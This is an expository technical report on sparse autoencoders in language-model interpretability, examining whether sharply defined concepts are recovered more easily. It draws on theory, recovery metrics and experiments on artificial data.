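# Whether clearly defined features are easier for sparse autoencoders to recover from language models

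## What sparse autoencoders do, and what "clear" and "recovered" mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its components. Two papers established it for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer model at Anthropic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies.

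The hope is that each part an SAE finds will match one feature that the model uses. This seems more likely for sharply defined features, such as "this text is in Arabic script", than for blurred or tangled ones. Whether this is true can depend on what "clear" and "recovered" mean, and each word has several meanings in this literature.

### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a language model computes an activation for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The activation is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers usually can't interpret it by reading one entry, or neuron, at a time. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

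The usual way out is to suppose that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, whether or not those directions line up with neurons. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its activation should contain a contribution for tennis, one for each player, one for an event in England, one for a decisive victory, and nothing for the enormous number of features the headline has nothing to do with. This is a hypothesis about language models, and Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are really what models consist of or only a convenient description.

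A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Overlapping features seldom interfere as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the feature values. Results in compressed sensing show that, under suitable conditions, one can work out many thousands of values from a few hundred numbers when nearly all the values are zero, even though there are more unknowns than equations.

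Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens on all other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing features therefore lowers the loss, even though nothing is in superposition and each feature may be perfectly well defined.

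### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of values $f(x)$, one for each of its units, which researchers call latents:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a detector. The better $x$ lines up with the row, the larger the latent's value, and the function $\sigma$ (in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) keeps the latent silent unless the match is good enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

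$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Each latent has both a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both, but many SAEs let the two differ, so a latent's firing rule can suggest a different meaning from its direction.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, in its standard form

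$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, so a popular variant called TopK drops it and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.

Two settings, dictionary size and L0, matter throughout the rest of this report. Dictionary size is the number of latents, and it limits how many directions an SAE can learn. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and the researcher controls it through $\lambda$ or *k*. A low L0 forces the SAE to describe each activation with few latents, which usually makes the reconstruction worse.

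Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,200 artificial features packed into 100 dimensions, in which three current SAE designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. SAEs are trained on vectors, and the loss doesn't refer to concepts, labels or descriptions. How clearly people define a feature can therefore affect its recovery only if that clarity is associated with some property of the vectors, such as how often the feature occurs or how consistently the model represents it in one direction.

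### Ambiguous words, mixed units and vague concepts

Some words have several senses. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) give the example of "space", which can mean outer space or a gap between someone's teeth. They reserve "polysemous" for words like this and "polysemantic" for activations that serve several functions. A polysemous word need not involve an unclear concept, since outer space and a gap between teeth are easy to tell apart in a sentence.

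Polysemanticity is a property of a unit inside a network, and a polysemantic unit can respond to clearly defined concepts. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is an example, since a short program could pick out at least two of these. Latents can be polysemantic too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the 80 most active units for each of several concepts. Different concepts shared fewer of these units in the SAEs than in the underlying model, but they still shared some.

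Vagueness is a property of the concept itself. The standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a vague concept has borderline cases. Its example is a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measurement would settle the question. An example closer to language models is the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three annotators each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, every annotator chose either hateful or offensive, but they disagreed about which. Two annotators who disagreed in this way had often marked much the same words as their reason, which suggests that they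 read the post alike but drew the line in different places. With only three annotators per post, some of the disagreement may still be due to carelessness.

A vague concept can still have its own direction. A model could store hatefulness along a single direction, with larger values for more blatant cases, and an SAE might find that direction easily.

"Clear" needs two definitions. Concept clarity is how sharply a concept is defined before anyone trains an SAE. Researchers can measure it by checking whether a rule decides every case or how often annotators agree. Latent clarity is how well one short description fits a latent after training. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict when a latent would fire from a written description of it, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect correlation. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55,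 and another described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The hypothesis concerns concept clarity. Latent clarity is a poor substitute because a latent that has merged two features will be hard to describe and will match neither well, even if both were clearly defined.

### Measuring recovery

The commonest measure compares directions. For a feature with direction $a_i$, one looks for the latent whose decoder direction $w_j$ is nearest and records their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is

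$$\max_j \; |w_j^{\top} a_i| .$$

A value of 1 means that the two directions lie on the same line, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a value of around 0.04, so a value of 0.9, a common threshold for calling a feature recovered, is very unlikely to occur by chance.

We can't tell from a latent's direction when it fires. To measure that, we treat the latent as a detector of the feature and compute its precision $P$ (of the inputs on which the latent fires, the share that have the feature) and its recall $R$ (of the inputs that have the feature, the share on which the latent fires). F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both are. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on those in "we'll" and "don't", where other latents fire instead. As a detector of apostrophes in general,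 it has high precision and poor recall. Accuracy would hide such failures, because most features are absent from most inputs, so a latent that never fired would be correct on nearly all of them.

When many features are in play, the nearest-latent measure has a loophole: one latent can serve as the match for several features. The loophole matters in practice. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, searched an SAE for the small language model GPT-2 and found a handful of latents that were each the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) closes it by pairing latents and features one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and averaging over the pairs:

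$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j^{\top} a_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recommend training 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features. At least 12,288 features then have no partner. Because of the denominator, these features do not lower the score, so MCC in that setting measures the quality of what the SAE learned but does not measure how much it missed.

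All of these measures need a known answer to compare against. Artificial data supply one, but in a real language model researchers fall back on labelled examples or on a probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled activations to see what information the activations contain.

To show that a latent also has the right causal effect, a researcher has to intervene by removing or amplifying the latent and observing what changes. Bal did this in a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Each of the 22 had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, both in a well-trained SAE and in a deliberately degraded one. Yet for 2 of them in the good SAE, and 17 in the degraded one, the matched latent never fired when the feature was present, so removing it changed nothing. This happens partly because two features can point in exactly opposite directions. The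 usual measure ignores the sign, so a single latent can match both almost perfectly while firing for only one. The model is tiny and these proportions would not carry over to a real one, but the example shows that a latent can match a feature's direction without firing when the feature is present. Even a successful intervention has limits as evidence, because an edit can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain.

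### The prediction and its rivals

If the hypothesis is right, then when two features differ only in concept clarity, the clearer one will have a higher cosine similarity and a higher F1 in the same SAE. This is difficult to test because several other properties could produce the same pattern, and the two features would have to match on all of them.

Prevalence is probably the most serious alternative explanation. Peng and colleagues argue that as SAEs grow, they pick up features roughly in order of how common they are in the training data, so a clear concept might be easier to recover only because it is frequent. Co-occurrence is another possible explanation. If two features are always active together, no method can separate them from the activations alone, however distinct their meanings. Hierarchy is a special case in which one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".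 The latent for the general feature may then stop firing wherever a more specific latent fires in its place, which researchers call absorption. Magnitude also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when feature strength varied more between inputs, SAEs matched the features' directions better but detected their presence worse, since weak firings are hard to tell from the noise of overlapping directions.

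The SAE's own settings also affect recovery. In the same benchmark, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 artificial features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20 and 23.4% at *k* = 50. Because settings can change recovery this much, we can learn very little from comparing clear features in one SAE with unclear features in another.

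When a concept is vague, a low F1 may reflect the labels more than the SAE. If annotators disagree about half the posts, no latent can agree with all of them. Muhumuza and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers directly on the HateXplain labels, which were right on about 80% of the posts the annotators agreed on and 55 to 58% of the others. A fair test therefore has to compare the latent's score with that of a probe trained on the same labels, and measure whether the gap is wider for vague concepts than for clear ones.

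### The selection problem

In much work on SAEs, researchers sample latents from the trained dictionary, read the texts that activate them, and judge how many of the latents make sense. This is a reasonable test of whether latents are interpretable, but it cannot show that clearer concepts are easier to recover, because the sample excludes concepts that have no latent.

The hypothesis is about what share of clear features an SAE recovers, and estimating that requires counting the features it misses. Reading through the latents shows only how many of the recovered features are clear. Suppose a model has 900 sharply defined features and 100 vague ones, and an SAE recovers a third of each kind. It will recover about 300 clear features and 33 vague ones. Nine in ten of the recovered features are then clear, which may seem to support the hypothesis even though clarity made no difference to the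 chance of recovery.

An SAE can miss many concepts. Bal started with 83 hand-written concepts and found a matching latent in the GPT-2 SAE for 7 of them. Someone who looked only at the SAE's latents would not have known that the other 76 were missing. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an analysis of satellite data, also separates how specific each unit is from how many reference classes the units cover together. By a lenient standard, 151 of the 159 classes each had at least one coordinate of the original data that tracked them, while the SAEs covered between 111 and 146. This result is not evidence about language models, but it shows that sparse units can cover fewer classes than the coordinates they replace.

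Starting from a list of concepts also has drawbacks. When a search fails, it is hard to tell why. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the cause may be the researcher's choice of layer, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. With hand-written concepts, it is also possible that the model never represented the concept. The list is also biased towards clear concepts, because it contains only what somebody could name and label, and so omits features that a model uses but people have no word for.

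## What theory says decides whether a feature is recovered

Mathematical work on SAEs avoids having to draw up a list of concepts. The researcher assumes what the features are and how they combine into activations, then proves which features an SAE must find. The results hold only to the extent that the assumptions do, but they show which properties of a feature matter when nothing else can interfere. Four recent theories take this approach, and none has a variable for how clearly a concept is defined. In these theories, recovery depends on how many features are active at once, how often each one occurs, which features occur together, and how far apart their directions are.

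### When activations determine the features

An SAE can find a model's features only if the activations contain enough information to single them out. Suppose a model stores two features in a plane, one pointing east and the other north. An activation three units east and four units north could come from both features at once, or from a single feature of strength 5 pointing in that direction. A large collection of activations can show which description is right. If most activations lie on the east line or the north line, then "east" and "north" describe most of them with one active feature each, whereas any other pair of directions would need two for many of them. Features are identifiable when no other set describes the activations with as few active features, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the features, or doubling a direction's length and halving its values.

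Peng and colleagues prove a strong form of this result. They assume that a model has $M$ true features, that each input uses at most $K$ of them, and that the feature directions are spread out enough that no activation can be written in two ways using $K$ or fewer features. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs somewhere in the inputs, at many different strengths. Under these assumptions, any equally well spread set of directions that reproduces every activation exactly needs at least $M$ directions, or else at least $2K$ active ones on some inputs. If it has exactly $M$ directions and uses at most $K$ on each input, it is the same as the set of true feature directions.

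They illustrate this with vocabulary. A person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could describe the scene with one word, "sidewalktree", instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need to add a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first, so this vocabulary no longer uses fewer words. Trees and sidewalks are clear whether or not they appear together, but separate words for them become worthwhile because each sometimes appears without the other.

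Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion from conditions that are easier to compare with data. In their example, a model has to predict the word "burglary" from a muddy footprint and a broken window, so its activation at that point mixes a direction for each clue. Such a polysemantic activation is the usual weighted sum of feature directions. With the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, the sum becomes

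$$X = HV ,$$

where the $n$ rows of $V$ are the feature directions and $H$ contains their strengths, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. A researcher sees only $X$ and wants $V$.

The directions in $V$ are identifiable, up to a small error, under four conditions. Each activation contains at most a fixed, small number of features. The average strength of a feature, when present, is well above zero. Different directions are nearly at right angles. Features also seldom occur together, so that for every pair $i$ and $j$, the share of inputs with $i that also contain $j$ is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. This limit is about 6% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

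The last condition routinely fails in language. Every text about golden retrievers is about dogs, and nearly every text about Wimbledon champions is about tennis. The theorem does not apply to a model with even one such pair of features, though unrelated features may still be recovered. Chen and colleagues also define success leniently, accepting an alternative description in which several narrower directions add up to each original feature. An SAE that replaced "dog" with a latent for each breed could therefore count as successful, even though no single latent would have a high F1 for dogs.

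### What an autoencoder does with identifiable features

Features must be identifiable to be recovered, but training might still lead an SAE to a different solution. To address this, Chen and colleagues use a training method that adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires on a chosen share of the inputs. The bias sets how closely an activation must match the latent's direction for the latent to fire. They prove that in a simplified version with fixed biases, every feature ends up with a latent that points almost exactly along it.

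The chosen firing rate has to match how often the features occur. If each of $n$ features occurs on a few in every $n$ inputs, a latent that fires far more often than that must also be responding to something else. The proof therefore requires that the features be about equally common, and also that none be faint almost all the time, but some concepts in language are far more common than others. For real models, Chen and colleagues give different groups of latents different firing rates, but the proof covers only a single group.

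The proof also requires a very large SAE. When each input contains three equally strong features, the bound on the number of latents is roughly the cube of the number of features. The bound is this large partly because the proof treats each latent as if it trained alone. In an ordinary SAE, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains that feature, which pushes the other latents toward different ones. Far smaller SAEs recovered all the features in simulation.

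Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the reconstruction loss alone and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They assume that features are independent and equally sparse, and derive a solution in which the latents have exactly the right directions but can still take the wrong values.

Their example has three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has one dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 share the other and point in opposite directions along it. When the three strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because features 2 and 3 nearly cancel. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It recovers feature 1 correctly, but it makes feature 2, the strongest of the three, appear weaker than feature 1, and it misses feature 3 entirely.

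This SAE rebuilds the activation perfectly, and its directions have a cosine similarity of 1 with all three features. No other method could recover the true strengths from this input either, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. The model lost the information when it put two features on one axis and both were active.

Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs represent a feature better when it shares its dimensions with fewer others. This is the closest these theories come to the hypothesis that clear features are easier to recover. But sharing dimensions is a geometric property, distinct from how clearly a feature is defined. An SAE would represent a vague mood that has a dimension to itself better than a sharp concept, such as "is written in Arabic script", that the model stored opposite another concept. Cui and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting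 that the features that matter least to the task are the ones networks store in shared dimensions, which would make a feature's usefulness the deciding factor.

In their analysis, recovery becomes complete as the chance that a feature is absent approaches 1. Near that limit, an input almost never contains two features at once, so nothing can cancel out. This condition is hard to meet. If each of 200 features is absent from 99% of inputs, an average input still contains two. To keep the share of inputs with two or more features below 1%, each feature would have to be absent from about 99.93% of inputs, and most inputs would then contain no feature at all. A newspaper headline, by contrast, contains several people, places and topics.

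Other restrictions also limit how well the theorem applies to real SAEs. It requires all features to point in directions at least 90 degrees apart. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, far fewer than the number of features the superposition hypothesis allows. Cui and colleagues also leave out the bias and the sparsity penalty. Without these, or a cap on the number of active latents, an SAE with two latents per dimension, one for each way along the axis, can reconstruct every activation perfectly whatever the features are. A negative bias can suppress the weak interference between directions that are nearly at right angles. Chen and colleagues rely on such biases, and their proof allows several features to be active at once. The theorem is therefore a good warning about features that are dense and strongly opposed, but it does not establish that SAEs fail whenever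 two features are active together.

### Prevalence and the size of the dictionary

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than a language model has features, so an SAE can't give every feature its own latent. Peng and colleagues address this case with what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, the share of inputs on which it is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total prevalence of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common:

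$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)} ,$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the prevalence of the $j$-th most common atom. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

for some constant $C$ that does not depend on the number of latents or atoms. Recovery here covers both direction and firing. For any threshold short of a perfect score, there is a $C$ that guarantees a latent with a cosine similarity above it and a latent with an F1 above it.

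In outline, the proof compares two SAEs. One gives a latent to each of the $m$ most common atoms and ignores the rest, so its error is about $T(m)$. The other fails to represent atom $i$, so its error is at least on the order of $p_i$. If $p_i$ is many times larger than $T(m)$, the second SAE is far from optimal, so any SAE with close to the lowest possible loss must represent atom $i$. The hard part is showing that a low error on the inputs containing an atom forces some latent to align with it, because the SAE could in principle use different groups of latents for different inputs.

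A power law makes the guarantee concrete. Suppose that prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, so that $p_{(i)} \propto i^{-2}$. The tail is then

$$T(m) \propto \sum_{j>m} j^{-2} \approx \int_m^{\infty} x^{-2}\,dx = \frac{1}{m} ,$$

and the condition $i^{-2} \ge C/m$ becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. With 4,096 latents the guarantee covers the $64/\sqrt{C}$ most common atoms. That is 64 if $C$ is 1 and only 6 if $C$ is 100, and the theorem establishes that a suitable $C$ exists without saying how large it is. An SAE with 131,072 latents, 32 times as many, raises the figure from 64 to about 362. A flatter distribution makes matters worse: with an exponent of 1.5 the guarantee for 4,096 latents covers on the order of 16 atoms, and with an exponent of 1 or less Peng and colleagues give no such guarantee.

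These numbers are lower bounds. SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms in simulations, so an atom below the threshold won't necessarily be missed. The theorem shows that a near-optimal SAE of the right sparsity must contain every sufficiently common atom, however hard the atom is to define. The main condition is that, for every pair of atoms, each appears without the other in at least a fixed share of its occurrences. The theorem doesn't prove that SAEs learn the less common atoms strictly in order of prevalence.

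Hierarchies violate this proviso, since a golden retriever is never present without a dog. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, in which an atom's prevalence has to be large compared with the tail beyond the first $m/3$ families. This version guarantees the firing pattern of each atom but not its direction, and there is a simple reason for the difference. If $a_p$ and $z_p$ are the parent's direction and strength, and $a_c$ and $z_c$ the child's, then for any number $\lambda \ge 0$

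$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p) .$$

When one concept is nested inside another, the child feature's direction can shift along the parent's without changing the reconstruction, the number of active features or the inputs on which each feature fires. A latent could detect golden retrievers perfectly and still have a low cosine similarity with the direction that the model uses for them, so F1 is the safer measure of recovery for nested concepts.

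### How clear concepts end up in one latent

A small SAE can mix several atoms that lack latents of their own into one latent. Peng and colleagues found such a mixture in an SAE with 4,096 latents, which they trained on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector. The latent fires on texts about mathematical transforms, on a question about a Photoshop shortcut, and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. Its direction is approximately a sum of five directions from an SAE with 131,072 latents. These five directions stand for the word "transform", the idea of change, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, and sequences of geometric transformations.

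The larger SAE has separate latents for the toy franchise and the electrical device. A question about Autobots activates the franchise latent at 0.242 and the electrical one at only 0.032, while a question about a type of transformer core activates mainly the electrical one. The smaller SAE merged the two concepts even though they are very easy to tell apart. The components of the mixed latent don't all contribute to its firing. Its direction includes change, but many texts that activate the larger SAE's latent for change don't activate the mixed latent. Peng and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, and the larger SAE's latents are only stand-ins for the atoms, since some of those latents may be mixtures too.

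They explain such mixtures by correlation between atoms and a shortage of latents. For example, suppose a "pet" atom is active whenever a "dog" or "cat" atom is. An SAE with one latent for these atoms learns a direction close to "pet", with a little dog and cat in it, and the latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the SAE does best by learning pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, which leaves no latent for pets in general. With three, it can give each atom its own latent. By this account, the general concept can disappear from a medium-sized SAE and return in a larger one, although its definition has not changed. Limiting the number of active latents encourages the same mixtures, because a pet-plus-dog latent lets the SAE represent a dog with one active latent instead of two.

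Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when mixing lowers the error. They describe an SAE by its rate (another name for L0), its distortion (the mean squared reconstruction error) and its polysemanticity

$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( 1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(w_i, v_\ell) \Big) ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $v_\ell$ that of concept $\ell$. A latent that lines up with one concept contributes 0. An equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each, so it scores $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$, and an equal mixture of ten scores 0.9. $P$ is an average over latents, so an SAE with one pure latent and one equal mixture of two scores 0.25. It measures purity and ignores coverage. A thousand latents that all point along the same concept have a $P$ of 0 and miss everything else.

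The smallest interesting case has two orthogonal concepts, A and B, each a direction of length 1, and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that both concepts are present and $r$ the probability that only B is present. If each concept has its own latent, the SAE reconstructs the input exactly when only one concept is present. When both are present, it can represent only one, and the missing part has squared length 1, so the expected squared error is $q$.

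Now replace the latent for B with the mixture $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ and keep the latent for A. Inputs with both concepts lie exactly along the mixture, so their error is zero, and A alone still has its own latent. When B appears alone, the best the mixture can do is $(A+B)/2$, which differs from B by half a unit in each of two directions, for a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The expected error is $r/2$. Mixing therefore wins whenever

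$$\frac{r}{2} < q , \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < 2q ,$$

or, in words, when A is present on more than a third of the occasions on which B is. How clear the two concepts are doesn't come into it.

An SAE isn't restricted to these two options. If the latent for B tilts towards A by an angle $\varphi$, the expected error is

$$q\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi) + r \sin^2 \varphi ,$$

which is lowest where $\tan 2\varphi = 2q/r$. Any co-occurrence at all makes a slight tilt worthwhile. At $r = 2q$, where the pure latent and the equal mixture tie, a tilt of 22.5 degrees cuts the error from $q$ to about $0.59q$. The tilted latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with B, so by the common threshold of 0.9 it would count as a recovery. It falls below that threshold once A accompanies B about 39% of the time. Co-occurrence thus wears away at recovery gradually, and the choice of threshold decides when a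 researcher calls the feature lost.

Mencattini and colleagues use a stricter model in which concepts are either on or off and a latent can only add whole concepts to the reconstruction. Their condition for merging two concepts in this way is also stricter, requiring B to occur with A more often than without it. They also show that having too few latents has a similar effect when two latents may be active at once. If an SAE has no latent for a third concept C, adding C to the latent for B lowers the error when C accompanies more than half of B's occurrences.

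The outcome depends on how often concepts occur together, which isn't the same as how correlated they are. Two independent concepts that are each present on 60% of inputs have zero correlation, yet $q$ is 0.36 and $r$ is 0.24, so the equal mixture beats separate latents by a wide margin. Two concepts that are each present on 1% of inputs, and together on 0.3%, occur together thirty times as often as they would if they were independent, but separate latents are still better because $q$ is 0.003 and $r$ is 0.007. Equal mixtures are therefore little risk for independent features as sparse as those usually assumed for language models. The risk is for concepts that depend heavily on one another.

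For any ceiling on distortion, there is a lowest rate that an SAE can achieve. Adding a ceiling on polysemanticity can only raise that rate or leave it unchanged, because the new ceiling rules out some SAEs and adds none. The same holds for the lowest distortion at a fixed rate. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether polysemanticity can sometimes be limited without raising either rate or distortion.

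To measure how much worse a pure SAE does, Mencattini and colleagues return to orthogonal on-or-off concepts. In a pure SAE, every concept present on an input either uses one active latent or adds one unit of error, so the average number of active latents (the rate) plus the average error (the distortion) always equals the average number of concepts per input. Suppose inputs contain five concepts on average and a mixed SAE reaches an error of 1 with three active latents. A pure SAE needs at least four to reach the same error. The result assumes that the best SAE with three active latents is mixed, which depends on the data.

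Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing polysemanticity without increasing error requires changing the training data, not the architecture. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with suitable sparsity to separate mixtures. The two claims are compatible, since purity increases error when size and rate are fixed. In the example with A and B, allowing two active latents removes the error, and both latents can be pure.

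### Where clarity could enter

In these theories, clarity can affect whether a feature is recovered only by changing how sparse the feature is, how separate its direction is from others, or which other features it occurs with. Clarity is plausibly linked to each of these, but none of the links is dependable.

Sparsity is the most promising link between clear definition and recovery. A model can set "is written in Arabic script" to exactly zero on most English texts. Formality is present to some degree in almost any sentence, so if the model stores it as a graded value, it may seldom be zero. It would then be active alongside nearly every other feature, often faintly, a situation that Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues have to exclude. But "is written in English" is just as clear as the Arabic concept, and it is active on most of those English texts. Many other clear concepts, such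 as the name of a minor village, are so rare that a latent for them would barely reduce a small SAE's loss. Recovery is easiest when each input contains few features and the feature in question is more common than the long tail of rare ones, and a clear definition doesn't guarantee either condition.

Training may push the directions of two concepts apart when the concepts tend to be followed by different words, and such concepts may also be easier for people to define. A loosely defined concept might instead have a slightly different direction in each context, so no single latent would fit it. The theories can't support these conjectures about how language models learn, because they all take the directions as given.

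The low co-occurrence condition may even favour vaguer concepts. Precise definitions often create strict implications, such as that every square is a rectangle and every golden retriever is a dog. The narrower concept then always occurs with the broader one, which violates the condition, and a small SAE can reduce its loss by mixing the two. Vague concepts such as "hateful" and "offensive" also overlap heavily, but each can appear without the other.

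All of this assumes that activations are exactly sums of sparse features in fixed directions. Real activations may also contain noise, or structure that no sparse set of directions captures. Peng, Cui, Mencattini and their co-authors analyse SAEs at or near the lowest possible loss, but actual training may end at a higher loss. The recovery principle also requires the SAE's sparsity to match the number of atoms per input. That number is unknown for language models, though simulations suggest the match need not be exact. Peng and colleagues tested the principle's consequences on two text-embedding models, and they suggest studying the internal activations of other language models next.

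The theories still predict that an SAE should recover two features equally well if they differ only in clarity. If it recovered the clearer one better, that would suggest that clear concepts have some property that affects recovery but is missing from all four theories.

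## Tests on artificial data with known features

Experiments on artificial data show what SAEs learn in actual training, even when it doesn't reach the low loss that most of the theories assume. The researcher chooses a set of directions to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of randomly selected features, each scaled by a random strength. The SAE is trained only on these sums. The researcher then compares the SAE's decoder directions with the true ones and counts the matches.

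Artificial data suit this question well because every feature is clearly defined. Each feature is a fixed direction, and researchers can check the recorded random draws to see whether it is on for a given input, so there are no borderline cases or disagreements between annotators. If a clear definition were enough for recovery, sparse autoencoders would recover all of these features.

### Early success with mild crowding

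In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published one of the first tests of SAEs on artificial data with known features, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers used random directions as the features, twice as many as the data had dimensions. To imitate real activations, they varied how common the features were and made them tend to occur together. They then trained a simple SAE with the standard sparsity penalty and one latent per feature. They scored it by the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

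The SAE recovered nearly all of the features as long as the penalty's weight was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set also worked, though they needed a heavier penalty. When the penalty was too light, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but matched the features poorly. The researchers had thought it plausible that every SAE would do this, finding directions that helped reconstruction but had little to do with the true features.

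Unequal frequencies and correlations therefore did little harm in this setting. But when Conjecture applied the same method to a small language model, the results looked different enough from those on artificial data that the researchers called for further experiments to explain the difference.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* objects that two features per dimension make the problem too easy, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Its own experiment uses 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The features occur independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data.

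The experiment compares TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE rebuilds the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. This encourages the first latents to learn common, general features. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent is above 0.8, which is more lenient than the usual 0.9.

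In one version of the data, each feature is on for 0.625% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of them, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

This result rules out most alternative explanations for a missed feature. All the features were equally common, and none depended on another. The 3,200 latents were enough for each feature to have its own, so the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues does not explain the misses either. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The SAE's design and the way it trained made the difference between near-total success and near-total failure.

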